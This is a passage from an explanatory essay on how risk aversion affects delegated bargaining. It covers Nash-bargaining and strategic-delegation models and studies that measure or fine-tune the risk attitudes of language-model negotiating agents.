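When only the first side is cautious, it makes more deals but gets a smaller share of each, and its average hardly changes. When both are cautious, each gains about 7 units. The numbers depend on Rasmusen's formula for breakdown, which he chose for simplicity. Still, a side can lose little by being cautious alone, and both sides can gain when both are cautious, which matters if the same company supplies the agents on both sides.

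### Separating the stakes from the attitude

So far, a failed negotiation has left each side where it started. Often it leaves them worse off, for example when it leads to a strike or a war. Suppose that breakdown costs the principal *L* units in the one-demand example. The risk-neutral agent now maximizes

*d* × (1 − *d*/100) − *L* × *d*/100,

and demands (100 − *L*)/2. If *L* is 60, it asks for only 20 units and gets a deal 80% of the time. Its average result is 4 units, whereas demanding 50 would lose 5 on average. Once *L* reaches 100, it should accept whatever it can get.

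This agent behaves very cautiously even though it is risk-neutral. A risk-neutral agent facing a loss of 33.3 makes the same demand as the square-root agent with nothing to lose, so nobody could tell from a single demand whether the caution comes from the agent's attitude to risk or from the stakes.

To separate the two causes, give the square-root principal 100 units in the bank and apply the square root to their total holdings.

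| Principal | Demand if breakdown costs nothing | Demand if breakdown costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50 | 20 |
| Square-root, with 100 in the bank | 48 | 11 |

Raising the loss from breakdown from 0 to 60 lowers the risk-neutral principal's demand by 30 units. The risk-averse principal demands 2 units less than the neutral one when there is no loss, and 9 less when the loss is 60. In this example, most of the caution in high-stakes talks therefore comes from counting the loss correctly, so a mandate should state the loss as a number. If the designer instead makes the agent more risk-averse to represent the danger of a war, the agent will carry that caution into talks where little can go wrong. If someone later adds the loss to the mandate, the agent will count the danger twice.

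The counterpart's loss if talks fail also matters. In Nash's model, if failure would cost one of two risk-neutral sides 60 and the other nothing, the first side's share falls to 20, as in the demand example. If both would lose 60, the split returns to 50–50. A war that would hurt both countries equally therefore gives both a strong reason to avoid breakdown, but gives neither a reason to accept worse terms. An agent that considers only its own side's loss will concede more than it needs to.

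### When the deal itself is a gamble

The theorem by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler applies to deals whose outcomes are certain. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can be an advantage when a deal might leave a side worse off than no deal. The more averse someone is to that risk, the better the terms they need before they will sign.

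For example, a contractor with 100 units in the bank negotiates a fee with a risk-neutral client, to whom the job is worth 100. The job is equally likely to cost the contractor nothing or 100. A risk-neutral contractor would accept any fee above 50, and Nash's rule sets the fee at 75. A cautious contractor, with square-root utility over total holdings, needs at least 56.25 and gets about 77.5. If the cost were certain to be 50, the cautious contractor would get only about 74.3, because caution about losing the contract lowers the fee. Caution about the uncertain cost more than offsets that effect, but the higher fee is mostly compensation for the risk. After allowing for that risk, the deal is worth about 22 units to the cautious contractor, compared with 25 to the neutral one.

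The effect reverses if the gamble is what happens without a deal. Lippman and McCardle (2012), in *Embedded Nash Bargaining*, prove that a more risk-averse side then gets less under Nash's rule. Their example is a lawsuit over $1 million between an extremely cautious litigant and an almost risk-neutral opponent. At trial, the cautious litigant would receive between $100,000 and $900,000, and $405,000 on average. This litigant settles for $111,907 if the opponent makes all the offers, on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, but for $428,955 if the litigant makes them all. Fear of trial can therefore cost the litigant most of the average trial award when the opponent makes the offers.

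The size of the surplus may also be uncertain. In *Sharing a Risky Cake*, Baqaee and Watt (2010) study sides that must agree on a division before they know the total, but can make each side's amount depend on it. If one side is neutral and the other is risk-averse, Nash's rule gives the risk-averse side a fixed sum, which is smaller the more risk-averse it is, and the neutral side bears all the uncertainty. With an average of 100 units, the square-root principal gets 33.3, provided the total never falls below that amount. It would get the same from a certain 100 units, so it gives up nothing extra for the insurance. Baqaee and Watt suspect that greater caution also lowers a side's average share when both are risk-averse, but they could not prove it.

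Many contracts assign the risk to one side in advance. An employer who pays fixed wages, for example, keeps whatever is left, in good years and bad. In *Prudence in Bargaining*, White found that making a risk-averse side's payoff uncertain typically increases what it receives on average, because the uncertainty makes it more patient. Suppose two sides with square-root utility divide €20 under Nash's rule. Each gets €10. Now suppose the total is equally likely to be €12 or €28, and one side receives a fixed payment while the other keeps the rest. Under Nash's rule, the fixed payment is €8.40. The side that bears the risk receives €11.60 on average, which it values as much as a certain €10, so it is no worse off than before.

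Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, tried this with 48 students at Maastricht University. Pairs had four minutes to agree on a fixed payment to one side, out of either €20 or an uncertain sum averaging €20. The other side kept the rest. As White's theory predicts, the side that bore the risk got more on average as the risk increased. At any given level of risk, more cautious bargainers got less, which fits the older theorem. But disagreement rose from 4% when the sum was certain to nearly 20% when it was riskiest, although the theory predicts none. Embrey and colleagues attribute this to different ideas of fairness. The fixed-payment side may consider half the average fair, while the other side expects extra for taking the risk.

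They also found that the less cautious risk-bearers gained the most, contrary to the theory. This may be because their counterparts couldn't see how cautious they were and paid them what an average person would want for bearing the risk. A bold agent may be able to collect the same premium if its counterparts assume it is as cautious as most people.

### Caution about chances instead of amounts

All these calculations represent caution with the curve that converts amounts into utility. Volij and Winter instead use a theory by the economist Menahem Yaari, in which a cautious person values money in proportion to its amount but gives less weight to favorable chances. For instance, someone who treats a probability *p* as *p*² would value an even chance of 100 units at 25, as the square-root principal does.

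Under Nash's rule, however, this person gets 50 units against a neutral side. The deal involves no chance, so their attitude to chance doesn't affect it. Volij and Winter reach the same result for alternating offers when the sides are merely impatient. But when both sides in their model are risk-seeking, the side that becomes more risk-seeking loses.

Volij and Winter show that if each rejection carries a fixed chance of ending the talks, someone who squares probabilities bargains exactly like someone with square-root utility. Caution therefore again reduces that person's share to about 33.3 against a risk-neutral counterpart. As a result, two principals who give the same answer about a coin toss can lose different amounts to caution when delay is the only pressure to settle, but the same amount when the talks might collapse.

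Thoma distinguishes people for whom each extra dollar matters less as they get more from people who simply dislike gambling. Yaari's theory describes the second kind. In slow talks that are unlikely to collapse, such a principal has little reason to accept a smaller share, so an agent that models their preferences with a square-root utility function would give away too much.

### Assumptions that real negotiations break

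Lippman and McCardle state that both sides in their model know all the probabilities, payoffs and utilities. Real negotiators seldom know even their own side's utilities this well. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne examines what happens when risk attitudes are private. Two sides each demand more than half of a stream of output, and they produce nothing until one of them gives in. More risk-averse people concede earlier. When their potential opponents become more risk-averse, people benefit if everyone comes from the same population but are worse off if each side comes from its own.

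Osborne also finds that when the sides can choose their opening demands, the less cautious side can gain by pretending to be more cautious than it is. In Nash's model, negotiators instead have an incentive to appear bold. An agent that always bluffs in one direction could therefore harm its principal, and there is no general theoretical result showing which direction is better.

The usual rule that caution lowers a bargainer's payoff can also fail when information is perfect. Kohlscheen and O'Connell (2008), in *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game*, find that risk aversion may increase the payoff if the sides discount the future at a constant rate. The rule is better supported when the talks might collapse than when the sides are only impatient.

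Most of the models also have the sides divide a single thing once. *Divide the dollar and conquer more* (Grech and Tejada, 2018) instead applies Nash's rule to a sequence of negotiations. Suppose the neutral and square-root sides divide 50 units, without considering that they will later divide another 50. The cautious side gets 16.7 units the first time. Because it already has those units, it has less to fear from a breakdown in the second negotiation, and it gets 22.6 more. Its total is 39.3 units, compared with 33.3 from a single negotiation over the full 100. If the mandate allows it, an agent might therefore get more for a cautious principal by settling one part of a contract before starting on the next.

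When a negotiation covers several issues, each side can concede on one to gain on another. A cautious buyer might pay a higher price for a guarantee that costs a large supplier very little. If we looked only at the price, the agent's caution would seem to have cost the buyer a lot of money, even though both sides gained. The models also assume that an agent acts on its utility function, whereas a language model may concede simply because it tends to be agreeable.

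## Deciding whether the agent should differ from its principal

An agent doesn't have to be as cautious as its principal. In *strategic delegation*, a principal deliberately chooses an agent with different preferences to change how the other side behaves. *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) explains why this can work. How others act depends on how they expect a player to respond, and the player can change those responses by handing its decisions to an agent with suitable incentives. The principal's own preferences stay the same and remain the standard for judging the result.

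### Three delegates for one principal

Suppose the square-root principal again bargains with a risk-neutral counterpart over 100 units, and the two sides settle as Nash's rule predicts. A delegate with the principal's own utility function gets 33.3 units, and a risk-neutral delegate gets 50. Both amounts are certain, so the principal prefers the 50 despite being as cautious as before.

Even if a bolder delegate does better, a risk-seeking one, whose utility is the square of the amount, can do worse for the principal than a cautious one. Nash's rule lets the sides agree on lotteries as well as fixed divisions. For the risk-seeking delegate, the largest product of utilities comes from a coin flip for all 100 units. The flip gives the delegate an average utility of 5,000 and the counterpart 50, a product of 250,000, while no fixed division gives more than about 148,000. The principal values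 the coin flip at only 25 units, less than the cautious delegate would have obtained.

Forbidding lotteries may not solve this, even though the best fixed division under the product rule gives the delegate 66.7 units. Both negotiators prefer the coin flip to that division, because the counterpart would average 50 units instead of 33.3 and the delegate likes the gamble for its own sake. They could get around the ban by tying the price to something unpredictable, such as an exchange rate.

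The risk-neutral delegate has a milder form of the same problem. It and the counterpart are both indifferent between a sure 50 units and a coin flip for 100, so they could agree on the flip. The delegate therefore needs a tie-breaking instruction, such as to take the least uncertain of several deals with the same average. But that covers only exact ties. The delegate would still prefer a 51% chance of 100 units to a sure 50, though the principal values that chance at 26. A safer mandate would have the delegate convert each proposed deal into the principal's certainty equivalent and bargain risk-neutrally over those amounts. The delegate would then be risk-neutral about talks breaking down, but as cautious as the principal about uncertain terms.

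All of this assumes that the counterpart knows what kind of delegate it faces and responds to that knowledge. In the earlier example of a single demand, the counterpart responded only to the demand. The table compares the two situations.

| Delegate | Outcome under Nash's rule | Value to the principal | Value to the principal with a single demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root, like the principal | 33.3 for sure | 33.3 | 14.8 |
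| Risk-neutral | 50 for sure | 50 | 12.5 |
| Risk-seeking | Coin flip for 100 | 25 | 7.4 |

When the counterpart doesn't react to the delegate's type, no delegate can do better than one with the principal's own utility function, because that delegate already maximizes what the principal wants.

A counterpart who sees the delegate's boldness may still not give way. In Rasmusen's model, where toughness raises both a side's share and the chance of breakdown, two risk-averse principals with square-root utility who send delegates like themselves each get a result worth 22.2 units. If one sends a risk-neutral delegate instead, the counterpart becomes very slightly tougher and the chance of breakdown rises from 33% to 41%. The result is worth 20.1 units to the principal who switched and 14.2 to the other. A bolder delegate is therefore a good choice only if the counterpart would notice and concede.

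### What the delegation models assume the counterpart can see

In 1979, Crawford and Varian studied a simpler tactic, misstating one's own utility function. If each side can claim any function that isn't risk-seeking, and Nash's rule then settles the division, each does best by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other claims. *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (Segendorff, 1998) reports that Sobel extended this result in 1981 to bargaining over several goods and to Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. The result depends on everyone treating the claims as true. If nobody would believe a principal's claim to be risk-neutral, the principal can send a delegate who really is, provided the counterpart can see this.

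If both sides do this, they may gain nothing, since two square-root principals would have split the units evenly anyway.

Segendorff's own model shows that both sides can also end up worse off. Two countries each have one unit of resources to divide between a private good, such as health care, and a shared one, such as cutting carbon emissions. If they spend *x*₁ and *x*₂ on the shared good, the principal in country 1 has a utility of

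*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *θ* ln(1 − *x*₁),

where *θ* measures the taste for the private good. Each principal picks a citizen, possibly one with a different *θ*, to negotiate how much the countries will spend. Under *weak delegation*, the principals decide what to spend if the talks fail. Under *strong delegation*, the delegates decide that too. The table gives Segendorff's results when both principals have a *θ* of 0.2.

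| Arrangement | Negotiators' *θ* | Each country's spending on the shared good | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | – | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate themselves | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Strong delegation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

A delegate who cares less about emissions would cut them less if negotiations broke down. Under strong delegation, where the delegate controls the country's policy even after a breakdown, the other side has more to fear from a breakdown and so concedes more. Both principals therefore have an incentive to appoint such a delegate, and they end up worse off than if they had never negotiated. Letting the principals choose their delegates' powers doesn't solve the problem. In Segendorff's *Delegation of Bargaining and Power*, both principals chose to give their delegates full power, and the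 possibility of delegating left at least one of them worse off.

These models assume that the delegates know each other's tastes. Strong delegation also requires everyone to believe that the principals won't step in after a breakdown. The results are a good reason for states in a dispute not to let their AI delegates decide what happens after a breakdown. Preferably, both sides would adopt this limit.

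Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, give the delegate a minimum price instead of unusual preferences. A seller hires someone to sell an item and pays a commission only on the part of the price above a minimum *z*. Once the delegate learns that the item is worth *s* to the buyer, the two agree on a price of

*z* + *r* × (*s* − *z*),

where *r* is the delegate's share of whatever lies above the minimum. If *s* is below *z*, there is no sale.

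Suppose that *r* is one-half, the item costs the seller nothing, and its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Without a minimum, the seller gets 25 on average, before paying the delegate. The best minimum is 33.3, which raises the average to 33.3 even though a third of the sales fail. The buyer's average gain falls from 25 to 11.1, and about 11% of the total surplus is lost. In Cai and Cont's example, where the delegate must also put effort into bargaining, the best contract leads to no deal about 39% of the time and loses about 16% of the surplus. The seller still gains more than 65%.

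The best minimum falls as the delegate gets better at bargaining. If the delegate could win 90% of whatever lies above the minimum, the best minimum in the simple example would be 9.1. Rigid minimum prices should therefore become less useful as negotiating agents improve relative to their counterparts.

Cai and Cont assume that the buyer can see the delegate's contract and that the seller can't change it. But the seller will want to lower the contract's minimum price whenever the buyer values the item at slightly less, since both sides would gain from a sale. Buyers who expect this have little reason to take the minimum seriously. Cai and Cont cite work suggesting that secret or renegotiable contracts still have some effect, but they don't determine how much in their own model. They suggest that American car dealers address the problem by basing commissions on a car's invoice price. Salespeople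 then don't want to sell below that price, even though the dealer's real cost is lower because manufacturers later refund part of the invoice.

A delegate can also become tougher if failure pays well. Kirstein (2009), in *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining*, considers risk-neutral sides and a contract that gives the delegate a share *α* of any deal and a payment *F* if the talks fail. With 100 units to divide, Nash's rule gives the delegate's side

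50 + *F*/(2*α*).

For example, a delegate who receives 5% of the winnings, or 2.5 units if talks fail, negotiates 75 of the 100 units, and the principal keeps 71.25. If the failure payment rises to 5, the delegate wins all 100 and the principal keeps 95. In Kirstein's best contract, the delegate's share of the full 100 units and the failure payment each equal what the delegate could earn elsewhere. *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining* (Kirstein, 2024), the published version of the analysis, adds that the delegate's bargaining skill plays no role in the optimal contract.

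This is almost the opposite of the usual advice, which is to give risk-neutral agents a large share and penalize failure so that they work hard. Kirstein's model leaves effort out. The counterpart also has to be able to see the contract, and even then a small shortfall in the total can make the best contract backfire. If the total is 99 units instead of 100, the delegate can earn at most 4.95 from a deal and 5 from failing, so it refuses every offer and the principal pays for the failure.

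Kirstein suggests that the theory helps explain the 6% commission paid to real-estate agents, who earn only $600 for raising a sale price by $10,000. But under Kirstein's formula, a small share makes a delegate tougher only if the delegate is also paid when the negotiation fails, and these agents get nothing if the sale fails.

### Experiments with human delegates

People bargain very efficiently face to face in a laboratory, but real negotiations often break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, attribute the difference to principals usually bargaining through agents in real life.

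*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested delegation in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a division of a sum and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was required or optional. The commitment effect in the models above can't explain this, because the proposers did not use the delegates to commit themselves. People may blame a principal less for a harsh offer that someone else makes.

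By contrast, unobserved delegation reduced a responder's share, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. An AI agent with a reputation for being agreeable could hurt its principal in the same way, even if its mandate is strict.

*Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015) found the opposite effect for proposers in a variant of the ultimatum game. Principals hired agents in a competitive market, and proposals were significantly higher when principals had to use an agent than when they made the proposals themselves. Choy and colleagues conclude that the responder's power to reject and the terms of the agent's contract can both matter a great deal. Whether a human delegate gets a better deal than the principal would therefore seems to depend on details that most theories leave out.

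*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) tested whether principals choose aggressive delegates. The owners of two competing firms could pay their managers according to profit alone or add a bonus for sales. In theory, the bonus makes a manager more aggressive and the rival more cautious, so owners should choose it. They rarely did, and they had good reason, because managers with different contracts did not play as the theory predicts. As in Rasmusen's model, an aggressive delegate is of little use if the other side doesn't back down.

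### When both sides choose their agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of AI agents as a game. Each principal picks a model, instructions and tools, and their payoff depends on what the other principal picks. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither principal would gain by changing only their own. Madmon and Tennenholtz assume the principals are risk-neutral, but a designer could add the agent's risk attitude to the list of choices.

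In the main example, two principals bargain over a contract. Each can use a good but expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. The tool makes a deal worth more but also gives the second principal more bargaining power. Whatever the other does, each principal is better off with the cheap model, and the second is better off with the tool. These choices give each of them a payoff of 3.90. If both had used the expensive model without the tool, the first would have received 3.91 and the second 4.23.

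Madmon and Tennenholtz therefore want a mediator to influence the choice of agents before the negotiation starts. The mediator could be the platform that hosts the talks, and it would have several options:

- Banning some choices. Without the price tool, both principals would still use the cheap model, but their combined payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47.
- Paying for some choices. If two principals need to use the same communication format, a mediator can promise each a bonus for using a particular format when the other doesn't. Both then use it, and nobody collects the bonus.
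- Recommending a combination of agents to both principals, so that neither gains by ignoring the advice if the other follows it.
- Controlling what information the principals get when they design their agents.

They tested two of these interventions using results from bargaining games among 13 language models, all since overtaken by newer ones. In the equilibrium without mediation, one principal used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both to Google's Gemini models increased their combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models and giving vouchers to principals who complied increased it by about 30%, at a cost of about 10% of the original payoff.

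The first of these gains depended on also excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash. Leaving it on the list created a second equilibrium in which both principals chose it and did worse than with no mediation. A mediator therefore needs accurate estimates of how every pair of agents will perform, and these are hard to get when companies keep replacing their models.

*CoopEval* (2026) includes a different kind of mediator, which acts during the game. Language-model agents propose mediators and vote on them, and each agent can then let the winning mediator choose its move. Each principal can still send any agent it likes, but the mediator can't prevent harm from a badly chosen agent that refuses to use it.

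Madmon and Tennenholtz also note that one objection to their proposal is that markets may correct themselves as people learn which agents work, while restrictions could discourage innovation. They agree that many interactions need no mediator, and call for research on how to recognize those that do. Learning will probably not be enough to correct the choice of risk attitudes, because in Segendorff's model both principals understand the situation perfectly and still choose delegates who harm them.

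Another objection is that a ban can leave one principal worse off. Banning the price tool raises the first principal's payoff from 3.90 to 4.62 but lowers the second's from 3.90 to 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that mediators could be required to leave nobody worse off, and here a small payment from the first principal to the second would be enough to do that. They also acknowledge that a ban could hurt outsiders, such as the companies that make the tools. A platform that sells its own models would have a commercial reason to find that its competitors' models reduce welfare.

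### What changes when the delegate is software

Kirstein's contract works by paying the delegate, but software doesn't need to be paid. If the delegate could earn nothing elsewhere, the best share and failure payment both fall to zero, and the contract gives the delegate no reason to prefer one outcome over another. But a designer can get the contract's intended effect without paying the agent, by having it act as if failure were worth, say, 50 units to its principal. Against a risk-neutral counterpart who knows this, Nash's rule gives the agent 75.

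When the same risk-neutral agent can make just one demand to an unknown counterpart, it asks for 75 units and gets them a quarter of the time. The square-root principal values that gamble at 4.7 units, a third of what an agent with the principal's risk attitude would achieve. If both sides program their agents to value failure at more than 50, no division of the 100 units will satisfy both agents.

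Segendorff's strong delegation is credible when everyone knows the delegate would be hard to replace, as with an elected president. But a principal can rewrite an AI agent's instructions in seconds, so a counterpart has good reason to doubt that the principal will keep to a tough mandate if the talks deadlock.

Using many copies of an agent may help a principal refuse to make exceptions. Cai and Cont point out that a seller who renegotiates with one sales manager will find it hard to refuse the others. A company with thousands of identical agents has even more to lose from making an exception, as long as others hear about it. But copying also helps the counterpart, who may be able to buy access to the same model and practice against it. Even without seeing the mandate, the counterpart could learn how quickly the agent usually concedes and which arguments work on it, and so may be able to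 tell when a principal falsely claims to have sent a tough agent.

Inspecting an agent's instructions could give the counterpart much better evidence about the agent's preferences than anyone has about a human negotiator's, but only if the agent actually runs on those instructions and the principal can't change them or send new ones during the talks. *Lying about Delegation* describes a version of this problem in an ultimatum game. Responders couldn't check whether the proposer had delegated, so a proposer could make the decision and claim that someone else had made it.

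Showing the whole mandate would be a mistake because it may contain the principal's reservation value. A trusted inspector could confirm only the agent's attitude to risk and who controls what happens after a breakdown. If two principals in the situation Segendorff describes could each verify this way that the other's delegate had no power over policy after a breakdown, they could agree to use weak delegation, which would raise each principal's utility from 1.223 to 1.327.

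## Measuring the risk attitude a model already has

A language model makes choices about risk even when its instructions don't mention risk. Anyone who wants a bolder or more cautious agent therefore needs to know what risk attitude each candidate model already has. Researchers mostly measure this with tests that economists and psychologists designed for people, and the same model can look bold on one test and cautious on another.

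### Four instruments

A *price list* is a series of choices between a gamble and a sure amount that rises from row to row. One row might offer a choice between a 50% chance of $20 and a guaranteed $8. The row where someone switches to the sure amount shows their certainty equivalent. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) compare gambles of different sizes by subtracting the gamble's average value from the certainty equivalent and dividing the result by that average. Someone who switches at $8 scores −0.2. A risk-neutral person scores 0, and the square-root principal of the earlier sections, who would take anything above $5, scores −0.5.

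Some lists offer two gambles in each row. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one from a survey in Dhaka. The first gamble pays 8 or 6 and the second pays 20 or 1, and the chance of the higher amount rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. A risk-neutral person switches to the second gamble in row three, and the square-root principal in row five. Anyone who still picks the first gamble in row ten has chosen a certain 8 over a certain 20, so that row also helps identify respondents who haven't understood the list.

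In *questionnaires*, respondents rate how likely they are to do risky things, such as take a skydiving class, on a scale from 1 to 7. The score is the average answer, over 30 questions in the most common version. This score can be used to rank models but doesn't yield a utility function.

A *portfolio menu* offers investments that differ in their expected return and in how much the return varies. For example, one might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. A few hundred such choices are enough to fit a utility function.

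*Written dilemmas* come closest to how people use chatbots. In one, a man is considering paying to train for a new career, which could work out well or waste his and his wife's money. The model under test writes advice, and a second model judges which of two replies is riskier. Many such comparisons produce a rating for each model, as chess results do for players. Fish and colleagues' judge agreed exactly with the people who wrote the dilemmas 66% of the time, compared with 39% expected by chance.

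### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave portfolio menus to twelve models and assumed that each model values a portfolio at

*V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²),

where *μ* is the expected return and *σ* the standard deviation, both in percent. The sum in brackets is the second moment, which is the average of the squared return. A model with a *β* of zero cares only about the expected return, and a positive *β* means risk aversion.

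In the sample menu above, the second moments are 125 and 544, so the riskier portfolio is better for any *β* below 7/419, or about 0.017. A choice between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30% has a lower cutoff, about 0.0057, and separates the models better.

Buchanan and Foster made each model answer with a single letter. The odds of the two letters then depend on the difference in utility:

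log(*P*(A)/*P*(B)) = *κ* × (*V*(A) − *V*(B)),

where *κ* measures how strongly the model responds to that difference. For models with public weights, the researchers could read the odds directly from the model's internal scores. They put most menus to the other models 20 times and counted the answers. They also presented each menu in both orders, to cancel out any preference for whichever option came first.

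All twelve models were risk-averse. Their *β* values ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B), nearly a fourfold difference. On the menu with the cutoff of 0.0057, Qwen would usually take the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

These numbers are useful for comparing models but not for writing a mandate. *V* is the average of *x* − *βx*², where *x* is the return, and that curve peaks at a return of 1/(2*β*). For Ministral the peak is at 44%, so for larger gains the formula implies that the model prefers less money to more.

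The models' choices were orderly in some ways. When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, every model always favored it. A model that preferred portfolio A to B and B to C nearly always preferred A to C, though Claude Haiku 4.5 failed this test about one time in seven.

The models had more trouble when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two, which should leave the odds between those two unchanged. Their index is 1 if the odds stay the same, and the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. A score of 0.12 corresponds to even odds becoming about 15 to 1. Most models' choices stayed the same despite such shifts because their preferences were strong to begin with, but a choice between nearly equal options can flip.

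The position of the options mattered in the same way. In tests of seven models with public weights, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was clearly better. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were about equally good. Bargaining tends to produce these close choices, because a skilled counterpart offers just enough to make accepting slightly better than refusing.

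Rewording the question could change the measured attitude even more than switching models did.

| Model | *β* with the original wording | *β* with a compact layout | *β* with other neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |

Meta's Llama went from the second most cautious of the seven models to the least cautious and then to the most cautious, although the portfolios stayed the same. Google's larger Gemma model hardly changed. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the models explain their reasoning before answering, the effect of position grew stronger, and *β* rose in two models and fell in the other two.

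The twelve models are mostly small or old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and all of them answered without reasoning first. A current agent that reasons for several minutes before making an offer may well have a steadier risk attitude.

### Training a model to a chosen attitude

Buchanan and Foster also tried to give Llama 3.1 (8B) a different risk attitude by fine-tuning it. They picked a target *β*, calculated the odds it implied for each menu, and trained the model to match those odds. They then tested the model on menus it hadn't seen.

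For a nearly risk-neutral target of 0.0001, the trained model's *β* was 0.000087. For a more cautious target of 0.0045, it was 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but each result is about four of their own standard errors away from its target. These differences are still too small to matter for almost any decision. The two training runs took about two and a half hours and just under an hour.

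A model could hit its target and still be inconsistent in other ways. An earlier version of the training also reached both targets, but the trained models scored only 0.36 and 0.59 for ignoring an irrelevant option, while the untrained model scored 0.92. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for being swayed by position or by a useless third option. This raised the scores to 0.95 for the risk-neutral version and 0.80 for the cautious one, which was still below the untrained model.

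The trained models were tested only on portfolio menus. The results are good evidence that developers can set a model's risk attitude precisely for one kind of question, but weak evidence that it would carry over to a negotiation.

### Which tests predict a model's advice

Fish and colleagues gave price lists, questionnaires and written dilemmas to 54 models from six developers, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They also recruited 547 people, not counting those who failed attention checks and similar tests. Of these, 254 each wrote two dilemmas from their own lives and rated AI replies to them, and the other 293 wrote replies to other people's dilemmas.

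Only 29 of the 54 models passed a screen for basic competence and for giving similar answers to the same question. The more capable models were more consistent on all eight tests in the study, though the evidence was marginal for one test.

Among the 29 models, questionnaire scores predicted how risky a model's advice was, but choices on price lists did not. This seems odd, since the questionnaire covers activities like skydiving, which no model will ever do, while price lists involve money, which many models will handle. Part of the reason is that the models treated price lists with $10 prizes as arithmetic. Fourteen of them had exactly the score of someone who always picks the option with the higher average payoff. The models' answers diverged only when Fish and colleagues raised the prizes to $1,000 or more, and even then those answers didn't predict the advice.

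| Model | Questionnaire (higher is bolder) | Large price lists (0 is risk-neutral) | Riskiness of written advice (0 is the average model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | −0.13 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | −0.43 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.93 | −0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.49 | −0.39 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.27 | −0.42 | 0.04 |

Claude Opus 5 was the fourth boldest of the 29 models on the questionnaire but the third most cautious on the large price lists. It gave whitewater rafting at high water a 5 out of 7, yet advised taking a guaranteed $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Fish and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire measures the model's openness to new experiences and the price lists measure its caution about money. If so, a buyer who wants an agent to negotiate prices may learn more from the price lists, although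 the questionnaire predicts advice better.

The questionnaire also predicts a model's advice only modestly. A model that scored one point higher on the scale was about 5 percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option. The boldest and most cautious of the 29 models were only 1.3 points apart, a difference of 6 or 7 percentage points in that likelihood. When Fish and colleagues tried the method on seven newer models, five passed the screen, and their advice roughly fitted the earlier pattern.

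The results for people were similar but weaker. Questionnaires slightly predicted which advice people preferred, but not how risky their own advice was. The risk attitude of the person asking had no detectable effect on the models' advice. A model that receives only a description of the problem will probably apply its own risk attitude.

### Does the attitude carry over between tasks?

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models make decisions instead of giving advice. Each model steered a simulated drone through hidden crosswinds, decided how urgently patients needed treatment, and divided money among three investments. It also rated the danger from 0 to 100 in every trial. The researchers fitted a curve showing how boldly the model acted at each level of danger it reported, and used the curve's average height as the measure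 of its risk attitude. This method distinguishes a model that underestimates a danger from one that recognizes the danger and goes ahead anyway.

Five of the models ranked in the same order in all three tasks, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most cautious, to GPT-5.2, the boldest. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest of all with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement after leaving out Grok 4. Dropping a model after seeing the results makes agreement look better than it is, but it can't explain all of the agreement here. If the orders were random, the chance that some five of the six models would rank in the same order in all three tasks would be below one in 2,000.

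These results conflict with Buchanan and Foster's less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues found that models kept their positions relative to each other, which they could do even if a change of task made all of them bolder. The models' reactions to rising danger did vary in strength from task to task. The researchers also didn't test the effect of rewording the instructions.

Still, rewording changed even the order of Buchanan and Foster's models, which shouldn't happen if the ranking is stable. The most likely explanation is that the two studies tested models of different capability. Llama and Ministral, which changed most, are small, and Fish and colleagues found that consistency improves with capability. But Grok 4 is not small, so a buyer can't assume that a capable model will behave the same way in a new task.

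Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 appear in both the table above and the study by Sun and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the more cautious of the two in all three of Sun's tasks and on the large price lists, but the bolder on the questionnaire and in its written advice. One pair of models proves little, but this result suggests that someone choosing an agent to act for them should be wary of relying on how the model advises others.

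### What the tests leave unmeasured

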